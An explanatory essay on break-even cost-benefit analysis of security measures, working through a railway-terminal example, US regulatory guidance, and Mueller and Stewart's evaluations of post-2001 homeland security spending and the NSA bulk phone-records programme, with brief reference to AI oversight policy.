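# Break-even cost-benefit analysis of security powers and its use for AI oversight

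## What break-even analysis asks and when it is used

Break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, is a form of cost-benefit analysis for decisions in which one important number is unknown. The analyst sets a measure's benefits equal to its costs and solves for that number. For a security measure, the unknown is usually the risk reduction, which is the share of the expected harm that the measure removes. A typical result is that a programme is worth its cost if it removes at least a quarter of the risk.

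US agencies use break-even analysis for counterterrorism rules, whose benefits nobody can observe directly. Outside government, political scientist John Mueller and civil engineer Mark Stewart used it to argue that most of the counterterrorism spending the United States added after 2001 was not worth the money. Proposals for AI oversight face the same difficulty. Analysts can at least estimate the costs of requiring AI companies to report on their models, having officials track the chips used to train those models, and requiring a licence to release them. But the benefits depend on the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened.

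### Where ordinary cost-benefit analysis stalls

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists every difference between a world with the measure and one without it, puts a dollar value on each, converts future sums to present values, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. US federal agencies have had to do this for major decisions for over forty years. According to the US Transportation Department's online FAQ *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, one trigger for a full analysis is an expected economic effect of $100 million or more a year.

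Standard cost-benefit analysis works well for a highway guardrail. Crashes happen every day, so engineers can compare deaths on roads with and without the rail. They have almost no such data for a barrier against truck bombs, because attacks on any one kind of target are rare, attackers adapt, and an attack that the barrier deterred leaves no record. The costs, such as steel, wages and time lost in queues, are fairly easy to find. The analyst therefore has a firm figure for the costs but none for the benefits. Treating the benefits as zero would make every security measure fail the analysis, while guessing them would let the guess determine the result.

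Gaps like this are common well beyond security. In *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), Robinson notes that the analyses of many major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. She is unsure why, but possible reasons include missing data, short deadlines, and the worry that a full analysis might undermine a policy the administration already prefers.

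One response is to leave the whole question to the officials who decide, on the ground that weighing priced effects against unpriced ones is a value judgement. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) accepts that the final decision rests with the President and his appointees, and presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help them make it. An analyst who cannot estimate the benefit can still work out how large it would have to be to equal the cost.

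### The formula and its rearrangements

For a measure against a rare harmful event, the yearly benefit is:

*benefit = probability × loss × risk reduction*

The probability is the chance per year that the event happens without the measure. The loss is the damage the event would do, in dollars. Multiplying the two gives the expected annual loss, which is the average yearly damage over a very long run of years. The risk reduction is the share of the expected annual loss that the measure removes, whether by making the event less likely or less damaging.

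In an invented case, the operator of a railway terminal is considering barriers and extra guards that would cost $5 million a year. The concern is a bombing that would kill 50 people and do $290 million of damage to property and business. To add the deaths to the damage, the analyst must assign them a dollar value.

US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will give up for small reductions in their own risk and is not meant as the price of a particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, which is also the US Department of Transportation's current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

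Fifty deaths at $14.2 million come to $710 million. With the $290 million of damage, the loss is $1 billion. If the yearly probability is 2 percent, the expected annual loss is $20 million. The analyst can now solve for whichever quantity is missing:

- **Required risk reduction** = cost ÷ (probability × loss). Here that is $5 million ÷ $20 million, or 25 percent. The barriers and guards pay for themselves if they remove at least a quarter of the expected annual loss.
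- **Required attack rate** = cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction). Suppose engineers are fairly confident that the scheme would remove 40 percent of the risk, but nobody trusts the 2 percent. Then $5 million ÷ ($1 billion × 0.4) gives 1.25 percent a year, or one attack every 80 years.
- **Highest justifiable cost** = probability × loss × risk reduction. With 2 percent, $1 billion and 40 percent, the operator could spend up to $8 million a year before the scheme cost more than it saved.

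When attacks are small and frequent, the first term of the formula is better read as an expected number of attacks a year than as a probability, because it can exceed one. For example, if each attack did only $10 million of damage, the same scheme would break even at 1.25 attacks a year.

Often both the probability and the risk reduction are in doubt. The formula then gives a set of pairs. For the terminal, the two must multiply to at least 0.5 percent, which is the yearly cost divided by the loss:

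| Yearly probability of attack without the scheme | Expected annual loss | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $50 million | 10 percent |
| 2 percent | $20 million | 25 percent |
| 1 percent | $10 million | 50 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $5 million | 100 percent |
| 0.2 percent | $2 million | 250 percent |

The last row describes a scheme that cannot pay for itself. No measure removes more than all of a risk, so any result above 100 percent settles the matter on these inputs, however good the barriers are. (The guards may do other useful things, such as stopping thieves, and those benefits need a separate entry.)

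The value assigned to a statistical life can change the threshold considerably. The Transportation Department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million. If the terminal example used that figure and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to $745 million and the required risk reduction would rise from 25 to about 34 percent. Anyone who reuses an old analysis therefore has to update this value along with the other prices. People also disagree about whether some lives should be assigned a higher value than others. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the adult figure for children, and a Federal Register (2026) notice cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's reply that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach.

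### The baseline

The 2 percent in the example is the baseline probability, which assumes that the new measure is absent but the terminal's existing police patrols, cameras, locked service doors and intelligence work against bombers remain in place. This is easy to get wrong because it is more natural to ask how dangerous an unprotected terminal would be. If that probability were 4 percent, an analyst who used it would credit the new measure with protection that the existing measures already provide. The analyst would calculate an expected annual loss of $40 million and a break-even risk reduction of 12.5 percent, half the true requirement.

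A baseline is also a forecast of what would happen without the new scheme. If the police already plan to add patrols next year, and those patrols would cut the probability to 1 percent, then the expected annual loss without the scheme would be only $10 million, and the scheme would have to remove half of it to break even.

Robinson points out that some effects of a regulation come from the statute behind it, or from companies that comply early because they expect the rule. An agency that mixes these with the effects of its own decision can mislead readers about what that decision does. An analyst doing a break-even calculation should therefore state whether the baseline includes the statute, and measure costs against that same baseline. An analyst who leaves out the costs of early compliance can't count its safety benefits.

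The same reasoning applies inside a package. Suppose that $3 million of the terminal's $5 million buys barriers, which remove 35 percent of the original risk, and the other $2 million buys guards, who remove a further 5 percent. The package removes 40 percent of the risk and needs to remove only 25 percent to break even, so it passes easily. But with the barriers already in the baseline, the guards fail, because they cost $2 million a year and prevent only $1 million of expected loss. A programme can therefore break even as a whole while including parts that aren't worth their cost, so it makes sense to run the numbers for each part that a decision-maker could drop.

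### The question in Circular A-4

The main US guidance is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, instructs federal agencies on regulatory analysis. Under the circular, agencies should carry out a threshold analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. The question is "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before "the rule would yield zero net benefits?", or how large the unquantified costs would need to be to bring net benefits down to zero.

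The terminal example can illustrate both directions. For the first, suppose the guards also prevent thefts worth $1 million a year, a benefit the operator can measure from past records. The unmeasured security benefit then has to cover only the remaining $4 million of cost, so the required risk reduction drops from 25 to 20 percent.

To illustrate the second direction, we can leave the thefts aside and suppose everyone accepts the 2 percent probability and the 40 percent risk reduction. The scheme then prevents $8 million of expected loss a year for $5 million, which leaves $3 million to spare. Suppose also that the guards search bags, and nobody has priced the intrusion. With 10 million passengers a year, the scheme still breaks even if the intrusion costs the average passenger no more than 30 cents. This doesn't establish what a passenger's lost privacy is worth, but it gives people a figure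 to argue about. This second use gets less attention than the first in debates about security, though it is the one that brings civil liberties into the calculation.

The 2003 text of Circular A-4 is in force. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced it on 9 November 2023. According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), the replacement applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, and OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025. Some accounts, including Robinson's, give January, but OMB's list of its memoranda dates the one on Circular A-4 to 12 February 2025. The list runs to 24 June 2026 and contains no later memorandum on the circular. In April 2025 OMB's director also restored the 1992 text of the companion guidance on federal programmes (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement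 of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

The return to the older text changes break-even results in at least two ways, so anyone checking an analysis needs to know its date. One is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future sums. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the 2003 default as 7 percent, and Febrizio and colleagues report 2 percent for the 2023 revision. The rate matters whenever the money is spent at the start and the protection arrives over years. If the terminal's operator paid $35 million once for barriers that last ten years, the equivalent yearly cost would be about $5 million at 7 percent and $3.9 million at 2 percent. To break even, the barriers would have to reduce risk by about 25 percent at the higher rate and 19.5 percent at the lower one.

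The other change concerns whose losses count. As Cordes describes the 2003 text, agencies should focus the analysis on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision allowed agencies to count some effects on foreigners abroad in the main analysis. This hardly matters for a railway terminal, but much of the loss from a pandemic, or from the worst accidents that people fear from AI, would fall outside any one country. If half the loss falls abroad, leaving it out doubles the risk reduction required to break even.

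Failing the test does not automatically stop a rule. Under a procedural rule that the Transportation Department issued for itself on 27 April 2026, the department must produce a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned determination that the case does not warrant one. If the assessment is negative, the department must explain why a rule is warranted anyway (National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026). Circular A-4 also leaves room for discretion. It warns that analysts "cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula", which Robinson singles out as one of its most important sentences.

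### Comparing the threshold with evidence

A break-even figure is a requirement and doesn't show whether the measure meets it. The 25 percent for the terminal was calculated only from the cost, the loss and the assumed probability, without any information about the quality of the barriers. To judge the measure, someone has to compare the figure with separate evidence, such as engineering tests of the barriers, exercises in which officers try to smuggle a dummy bomb past the guards, or the history of attacks on similar places.

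Comparing the break-even rate with past attacks can overturn a result that seemed to favor the scheme. If the scheme removes 40 percent of the risk, it breaks even if this terminal would otherwise be attacked once every 80 years, or 1.25 percent a year. Suppose the country has 200 such terminals and has had one bombing of this size in 50 years. That is one attack in 10,000 terminal-years, or 0.01 percent a year, so the break-even rate is 125 times the historical rate. The operator's starting figure of 2 percent, applied to all 200 terminals, would mean four bombings a year. The history may be a poor guide if attackers' aims have changed or if this terminal is a far likelier target than the others, but a defender of the scheme now has to give reasons for thinking so.

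## Calculating the break-even point for homeland security spending

The railway terminal example involves one operator and one threat. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied the same formula to the entire increase in US domestic counterterrorism spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They concluded that the added spending would have to prevent an implausibly large number of attacks each year to justify its cost.

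They did the calculation because, as far as they could tell, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not. In 2010, after studying the department for nearly two years, a National Research Council committee reported that it had found no risk analysis adequate for supporting decisions, except in the work on natural disasters. DHS often scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two scores, so a vulnerable and important building could qualify for protection even if nobody would ever attack it. Multiplying avoids this problem because a probability of zero makes the benefit zero.

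### The inputs

Mueller and Stewart put the cost at $75 billion a year. They assume that the government would have kept its pre-2001 measures anyway, so they count only the increase in spending. Yearly federal spending on homeland security was $50 billion higher in 2009 than in 2001, in 2010 dollars. They add $15 billion for extra intelligence work on domestic threats and $10 billion for state and local governments.

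This figure leaves out other costs they list for 2009: $10 billion that businesses spent on security, $4 billion in terrorism insurance premiums, $10 billion for the time passengers lost at airport screening, $3 billion for extra road deaths among people who drove to avoid the airport, and $30 billion in output lost to security regulations. These bring the domestic cost to about $132 billion. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost another $150 billion that year.

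They measure risk reduction against the risk that would exist with no protection. They assume that the pre-2001 measures and a public now alert to terrorism together remove 50 percent of that risk, and that the new spending removes another 45 percent of it, leaving 5 percent.

Nobody measured these shares, but Mueller and Stewart give reasons for crediting so much to the older measures and the public. Passengers and crew overpowered the "shoe bomber" in 2001 and the "underwear bomber" in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Michael Sheehan, a former New York City counterterrorism official, wrote that the big successes since 2001 had little to do with the new programmes. Governments also tend to adopt cheap and effective measures first. A RAND study of shopping centres found that reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest option, cut risk by 60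 percent, while searching bags at entrances cut it by 15 percent.

The losses range from $100 million to $5 trillion per attack. Mueller and Stewart call $100 million a high estimate for a small successful attack. They put the 2005 London transport bombings at no more than $5 billion and the 11 September attacks at $200 billion. The two largest losses would come from nuclear explosions, one at a major port ($1 trillion) and one at New York's Grand Central Terminal on a busy day ($5 trillion).

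The formula for the required attack rate then gives $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. The table's second column lists the rates Mueller and Stewart published, and the other two columns follow from their assumptions.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed with no protection at all | Attacks needed with only the older protection and public vigilance | Attacks the new spending must stop |
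|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 833 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year | 83 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion (London, 2005) | 33 a year | 17 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (11 September) | about 1 a year | 1 in 2.4 years | 1 in 2.7 years |
| $1 trillion (nuclear, port) | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 12 years | 1 in 13 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear, Grand Central) | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 60 years | 1 in 67 years |

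### What the 1,667 attacks are

In Mueller and Stewart's formula, 1,667 takes the place of the probability, so it is the number of attacks a year that would succeed if there were no security. The new spending stops 45 percent of them, or 750. Mueller and Stewart write that the new spending must stop 1,667 "otherwise successful attacks" a year, but their formula doesn't support that wording.

If each attack does $100 million of damage, a $75 billion programme breaks even by stopping 750 attacks, whatever share of the total that is. The assumed risk reduction only affects how many attacks there would have to be without the programme. If the new spending removed 10 percent of the risk instead of 45, terrorists would have to be capable of 7,500 attacks a year for it to break even, and it would still have to stop 750.

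Mueller and Stewart also use two different baselines. Their text defines the probability as the chance of a successful attack without the *new* measures, but the heading of their results table defines it as the chance without any security spending. If the older protections stay in place, as a baseline requires, the break-even rate is 833 attacks a year, and the new spending has to prevent 90 percent of them. They also say the new spending cuts the "remaining" risk by 45 percent, but they must mean 45 percent of the original risk, since they give the total reduction as 95 percent. Cutting the half that remains after the older measures by 45 percent would bring the total to only 72.5 percent.

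The same slip affects a smaller result. They calculate that if the new measures thwart one London-size attack a year, each dollar spent returns three cents in benefits. But three cents is the return if one such attack would happen each year without security and the spending removes 45 percent of that risk. Thwarting one attack every year would return almost seven cents.

Even the lower figure of 750 attacks a year, or about two a day, does not justify the spending. But the larger figure is the one that spread. The web page for *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) states that the spending would have to foil "up to 1,667 attacks" a year, and *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011), reproduced an abstract with the same claim.

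### The 2014 versions

In the table notes of *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculate how many attacks the new spending would have to stop to break even. Without any counterterrorism measures, there would have to be 300 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing, and the new spending would have to stop half of them, or 150.

The older measures and public vigilance now remove 45 percent of the risk and the new spending removes 50 percent, which makes little difference to the result. The estimated loss per attack has changed more. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the Boston bombing of 2013 cost about $500 million, mostly because the four-day manhunt closed businesses and kept visitors away. This is five times the earlier figure, so the number of attacks needed to break even falls from 750 to 150.

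They also say that a car bomb in Times Square would have cost roughly the same as the Boston bombing. A few months later, though, Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, went back to 1,667 attacks like the one in Times Square, which assumes a loss of $100 million each. They now correctly say that the new measures would have to stop 45 percent of these, or two a day. With the $500 million loss from their earlier article, the measures would have to stop about one every two and a half days.

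The earlier 2014 article also shows that the method can favour a programme. The FBI spent close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming its work removes 90 percent of the risk, this spending breaks even if there would otherwise be one attack like 11 September every 60 years, or six to seven attacks the size of the Boston bombing every year. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find the first rate plausible enough to justify the budget.

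If the FBI removed only 50 percent of the risk, it would still have to prevent six attacks a year at Boston's scale to break even, but the number that would have to occur would nearly double, from 6.7 to 12. They mistakenly say that the number it would have to prevent would nearly double. The 90 percent figure also rests on the assumption that the FBI works alone. Anyone who accepts it can't also credit the rest of the new spending with removing 50 percent of the risk, because the two would add up to more than 100 percent.

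Mueller and Stewart reach different results for other parts of the package. They find that hardened cockpit doors appear to be worth their cost but that air marshals are not. Protecting an ordinary office building would be worth the cost only if a sizeable attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it is.

### Counting deaths instead of attacks

A simpler version of the calculation divides the cost by the value of a statistical life. In the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), Mueller takes the $72 billion that the federal government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 and divides it by $15 million. That value comes from a study for DHS, which suggested that the usual figure might be roughly doubled for deaths from terrorism because people dread them more. The spending breaks even if it prevents 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had killed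 about seven people a year in the United States since 11 September.

The gap is enormous, but the comparison is less careful than the one in the 2011 article. The $72 billion is the whole federal counterterrorism budget, not the increase since 2001, so the baseline is a country with no federal counterterrorism spending. But the seven deaths a year occurred with all of that spending in place. The right comparison is with the deaths that would occur if the spending stopped, which nobody has observed.

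Counting only deaths also leaves out most of the damage from the largest attacks. Mueller and Stewart put the losses from 11 September at $200 billion, of which deaths account for $20 billion. The total is about $67 million for each of the 2,982 people killed. If future attacks did as much other damage per death, the $72 billion would break even at about 1,070 deaths a year instead of 4,800. The doubled value of life covers some of these indirect losses but far from all of them. Counting only deaths therefore makes the spending look less worthwhile than the full calculation does, at least for attacks like that one.

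*Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* contains an earlier version of the calculation, which uses $100 billion of spending and values a life at $14 million. Mueller and Stewart write that the spending would have to prevent between 6,000 and 7,000 deaths a year to break even, although the division gives slightly more than 7,100. They compare this with the Los Angeles Police Department, whose $1.3 billion budget would pay for itself by saving about 185 lives a year at the ordinary value of $7 million per life. The city has about 300 homicides a year and as many deaths in car accidents, so it is easy to believe that there would be 185 more deaths a year without any police.

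Before Stewart and Mueller turned to break-even analysis, they tried to estimate the benefit of homeland security spending directly. *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* examined a yearly increase of $32 billion and found that it cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved, while US regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. The paper's estimate implies that the spending saved about 50 to 500 lives a year, and a critic could simply reject that range. A break-even calculation leaves the number of lives open, so a critic has to propose a number and defend it.

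### Why they choose assumptions that favour the spending

Almost every input in the 2011 calculation is uncertain, and readers would have disputed any best guess. Mueller and Stewart instead chose values that they thought made the spending look better than it was. They left out many of the costs, assumed that total protection reached 95 percent, and used what they considered a high loss for a small attack.

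This strengthens a negative verdict because corrections can only make the spending harder to justify. If the $75 billion is too low and the other domestic costs are included, the total becomes $132 billion, and the spending has to stop 1,320 small attacks a year to break even instead of 750. If the new measures are less effective than Mueller and Stewart assume, there must be even more attackers for the measures to catch enough of them. Someone using best-guess estimates would have to defend each one separately.

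Because these assumptions favour the spending, they can only be used to show that it is not worth its cost. If the spending had passed the test, we would have learned very little, since realistic assumptions might have reversed the result. To show that a programme *is* worth its cost, an analyst would have to choose assumptions that count against it.

The argument also depends on every important input being biased in the same direction, and some of Mueller and Stewart's are not. The clearest example is the $100 million loss, since their own later estimate for a Times Square bomb is five times higher. The calculation also leaves out the other benefits of some homeland security spending, such as policing the border. Mueller and Stewart reply that fear of terrorism drove nearly all of the increase in spending, and that even if only half of it went on counterterrorism, that half would have to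 stop one Times Square attack a day to break even.

If we make both corrections, halving the cost and raising the loss per attack to $500 million, the spending has to stop 75 attacks a year to break even, or about one every five days. That is a tenth of the original threshold. The conclusion still holds for attacks of this size, but only because the original margin was so wide.

### Objections and replies

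The break-even figure describes a world without the new spending, so it already accounts for the objection that attacks are rare because the security works. The small number of attacks now is therefore not enough to refute it. Comparing the figure with evidence is still a problem, because all the recent evidence comes from a world with the security in place.

Mueller and Stewart look for evidence that security measures have distorted less, such as the plots that police uncovered. By 2014, there had been 54 cases since 11 September 2001 of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States. They had killed 19 people. Some had talked of toppling large buildings or bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge, but those schemes seem to have been far beyond their abilities. Others planned smaller attacks, such as setting off a grenade in a shopping-mall bin. Even if every plot had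 succeeded, there would have been fewer than five attacks a year over the twelve years.

Before the new spending, from 1970 through 2001, terrorism killed 3,338 people in the United States, according to a count cited by Stewart and Mueller. The 11 September attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing accounted for 3,194 of those deaths, and all other attacks in those 32 years killed 144 people. These figures show the death toll under the older protections alone, though they aren't a perfect control because al-Qaeda's aims or abilities may have grown later.

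Under the 2011 assumptions, if there would be 1,667 attacks a year without security and all the measures together remove 95 percent of the risk, about 83 attacks a year should still succeed. Between 2001 and 2014, only two Islamist attacks in the United States seem to have reached $100 million in damage, the Fort Hood shootings of 2009 and the Boston bombing, or about one every six years. If the new spending were stopping 750 attacks a year, it would be stopping about 4,500 for each one that got through. This is very hard to believe of any security system, especially given how few plotters the police have arrested.

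Mueller and Stewart argue that the government is unlikely to be keeping many more plots secret, because agencies usually publicise their successes. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* often heard officials speak of secret foiled plots, but when she asked for examples she could print even in general terms, she received none. Prosecutors may also have charged some would-be terrorists with lesser crimes, such as immigration offences, but none of those who served short sentences and went free appear in the 54 later cases. Secrecy might plausibly hide a few serious plots, but probably not hundreds a year.

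Deterrence is harder to measure, because people who give up before they start leave no plot to discover. Mueller and Stewart note that there were few plots in the months after 11 September, before most of the new measures were in place. They also argue that a determined terrorist who finds one target too well guarded can pick another. For instance, terrorists who attacked the military in the United States usually chose recruiting offices in cities over guarded bases.

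That reply works better for small attacks than for large ones, because someone who only wants to kill people can find a crowd anywhere. But if security pushes an attacker from an airliner to a recruiting office, it reduces the damage, and that reduction should count as a benefit. Mueller accepts in the 2017 chapter that security may have put airliners and military bases out of reach. The new spending needs to deter only one attack on the scale of 11 September every 2.7 years to break even, and the example of recruiting offices doesn't help us judge whether it does.

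For that we need some idea of how often such attacks would happen, and critics can object that the past is a poor guide. Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of DHS, argued that the country was if anything taking the threat too lightly in *I'd Rather Err on the Side of the Believers* (Cato Unbound, 2006), his reply to an essay by Mueller. Mueller and Stewart put the burden of proof on anyone who expects terrorists to become much more destructive, and they point to a long list of failed warnings. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur thought it almost certain that some terrorist groups would use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and after 11 September New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, expected dozens of attacks on the same scale.

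Failed predictions are a reason to distrust the people who made them, but an analyst who relied on the historical record in 2000 would have missed the 11 September attacks. A fairer use of history includes them. One such attack in the 32 years from 1970 through 2001 gives an expected annual loss of $200 billion ÷ 32, or $6.25 billion. At a cost of $75 billion, the spending would have to reduce risk by 1,200 percent to break even, which is twelve times the maximum possible reduction, even if we assume an attack on this scale happens every generation. The true rate is very uncertain because we have only one case, but it would have to be more than twelve times higher to change the result.

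Insurers also have to estimate future risk. In 2009 the median terrorism premium for a $303 million property was $9,541, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. The federal government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from a major attack, which weakens this inference because premiums could have been lower than the real risk warranted.

Eller and Gerber (2010), in *Contemplating the Role of Precision and Range in Homeland Security Policy Analysis*, argued that Mueller's earlier approach to protecting possible targets had critical limitations, and Mueller published a reply the same year. The 2014 article at least does not depend on a single assumed risk reduction, because its table covers reductions from 10 to 100 percent. Even at 100 percent, the $75 billion would break even only if 150 Boston-size attacks would otherwise occur each year.

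### Fear and overreaction

Terrorism can do harm beyond deaths and physical damage, because frightened people travel and shop less. Mueller and Stewart include these effects in the loss. For 11 September they count $70 billion to $140 billion of lost economic output, more than the deaths and the physical damage combined. They don't assume that every attack has such effects, and note that the Fort Hood shootings killed 13 people without causing much fear or economic harm.

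People may also care about why someone died. In *Corrective that goes too far*, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman responded to an earlier article in which Mueller had compared terrorism with car accidents. Byman accepted that cars kill more people, but said that we grieve more for murder victims and that governments should consider the intent behind an attack when deciding how to respond. Mueller and Stewart reply that ordinary people may feel this way, but officials should be risk neutral, which means treating equal expected losses the same whatever their cause.

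Analysts who agree with Byman can give these deaths a higher value in the calculation. But even if the $72 billion of spending in 2016 prevented 70 deaths a year, ten times the number that Islamist extremists actually caused, each death prevented would have to be valued at about $1 billion for the spending to break even. That is almost 70 times the doubled value that Mueller used.

Overreaction by governments is more serious. After 11 September the United States went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq war alone at $3 trillion. Mueller and Stewart leave such costs out of their main calculation. If we add the $3 trillion to the $200 billion and keep the rate of one attack in 32 years, the expected annual loss rises from $6.25 billion to $100 billion, and the break-even risk reduction falls from 1,200 percent to 75 percent.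 Mueller and Stewart generously assume that the new spending removes 90 percent of the risk that the older protections leave, so on these numbers its benefits exceed its cost.

They reply that the war was a choice. They argue that holding back is by far the cheapest counterterrorism measure and can be politically safe. Ronald Reagan withdrew US troops from Lebanon after a 1983 bombing killed 241 of them, and he won re-election in 1984. Canada did not start a war after the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight killed 280 of its citizens. They also point out that higher security spending didn't save the United States from the cost of war, since the country paid for both.

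Whether this succeeds depends on how much control leaders have. Byman thinks Mueller overstates their ability to influence public fear. If he is right, and another attack on that scale would probably lead to another war, an analyst should count the war as part of the loss whether or not it was wise. But the 75 percent figure relies on the large assumption that such an attack would normally lead to a $3 trillion war. If only one attack in ten led to a war like that, the expected annual loss would be about $16 billion and the spending would again fail to break even.

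### One nuclear attack

The other way to find the new spending worth its cost is to suppose that terrorists might explode a nuclear weapon in a city. In the 2011 table, if the Grand Central explosion has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the benefits of the new spending exceed its costs by $38 billion a year.

Experts have disagreed widely about the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on America. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that one was more likely than not within ten years. A 50 percent chance over a decade is about 6.7 percent a year. With a loss of $5 trillion, the expected annual loss is about $335 billion, and the $75 billion would break even if it reduced that loss by 22 percent. Mueller considers the chance vanishingly small. Joseph Cirincione, who wrote a reply to him on nuclear dangers, agreed that politicians, reporters and experts often exaggerate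 threats to national security. No attack had happened by 2014, but this is only weak evidence against Allison, because his estimate still allowed a chance of up to 50 percent that none would.

Mueller and Stewart reply that, whatever the probability of a nuclear attack, people who fear one should spend money on measures aimed specifically at preventing it, such as international agreements to track nuclear material and sting operations against smugglers. Spending tens of billions of dollars a year on general protection would do little against an atomic bomb.

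In terms of the formula, this means that a programme doesn't have one risk reduction for every kind of attack. The benefit is a sum:

*benefit = (p₁ × L₁ × r₁) + (p₂ × L₂ × r₂) + …*

Each bracket contains the probability, loss and risk reduction for one kind of attack. In the 2011 table, the risk reduction is 45 percent for every kind, from car bombs to nuclear weapons. If the new spending reduced the nuclear risk by only 2 percent, the benefit from that reduction would be $6.7 billion a year, less than a tenth of the spending's cost, even with Allison's odds of a nuclear attack.

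This is a good answer to anyone who uses the nuclear case to defend bag searches or concrete barriers. It is less convincing for the extra $15 billion a year spent on intelligence, which might well uncover a nuclear plot along with smaller ones, so for that spending the probability of a nuclear attack still has to be debated. With Allison's odds, the intelligence work would pay for itself by removing about 4.5 percent of the nuclear risk. If the true chance were a hundredth of his, it would have to remove about 450 percent, which is impossible, and the spending would have to be justified by its effect on other attacks.

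## Finding the highest justifiable cost of a surveillance programme

Mueller and Stewart knew the cost of the homeland security budget and solved for the break-even number of attacks. The budget for the US government's bulk collection of phone records was secret, so in *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment* (2014) they solved for the highest justifiable cost instead. They concluded that the programme would be justified only if its full cost stayed below $33.3 million a year.

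### The programme and its budget

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the programme in June 2013. The NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, was collecting the billing records of phone calls across the United States. The records included the phone numbers and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the agency could keep them for five years.

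The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The section allowed officials to demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. They read "relevant" broadly enough to cover everyone's call records, since any record might turn out to be linked to a terrorist.

According to Computerworld's *Costs of NSA phone records collection program outweigh the benefits* (2014), Mueller and Stewart suspected that even the government did not know the programme's cost, because counterterrorism spending had grown too fast after 2001 for officials to keep track of it. In a 2013 article for the Cato Institute, they gave the example of "fusion centers", offices where agencies pool information about terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security could say only that it had given these centres somewhere between $289 million and $1.4 billion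 from 2003 to 2010.

Solving for the highest justifiable cost is useful when a programme's budget is secret. Someone with clearance to see the budget can compare it with the threshold, and everyone else can consider whether the programme could plausibly cost that little.

### From 54 plots to about five

After Snowden's disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander said that the agency's surveillance had helped to identify or disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The list of plots was classified, so Mueller and Stewart used officials' public statements about it to work out how many cases could have involved the phone records. The security news site Threatpost quotes their steps.

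Only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States. Another 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. NSA officials had testified that 90 percent of the cases came from a different programme, PRISM, which collects the emails and phone conversations of foreigners abroad under section 702 of US surveillance law. The phone records therefore presumably played a role in the remaining 10 percent, or about five cases.

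This subtraction is correct only if no case involved both programmes, and at least one seems to have. The phone records may therefore have contributed to more than five cases. But even where they contributed, the programme prevented no loss if investigators would have stopped the plot without them.

In the most serious of the cases, Najibullah Zazi and two accomplices planned in 2009 to set off bombs in the New York subway. According to Mueller and Stewart's article for the Cato Institute, British intelligence passed on a tip about Zazi after he emailed an address it had long been watching. The plotters had also drawn attention to themselves by buying large quantities of possible bomb material with stolen credit cards. The authorities may have found the phone records helpful once they knew about Zazi, but they hardly needed a database of everyone's calls to investigate him.

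Alexander and the FBI's deputy director, Sean Joyce, described four of the 54 cases to Congress in June 2013. Phone records played a major part in only one of the four, in which a San Diego cab driver had sent money to a militant group in Somalia. That case involved no plot to attack anyone in the United States. Senator Patrick Leahy said the cases on the full list "weren't all plots and they weren't all disrupted". Mueller and Stewart suspect that officials chose their four best examples.

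Other counts were similarly low. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the New America Foundation found that the bulk phone records had an identifiable role in at most 1.8 percent of the terrorism cases they reviewed. Third Way's *Making the Security Case for Surveillance Reform* cites NSA testimony that the records had been uniquely valuable in only one case. President Obama's review group, which had access to classified information, reported that the NSA could not confidently name any case that would have ended differently without the programme. Richard Clarke, a member of the group, said "There's no benefit" in a radio interview for Marketplace (Marshall-Genzer, 2015).

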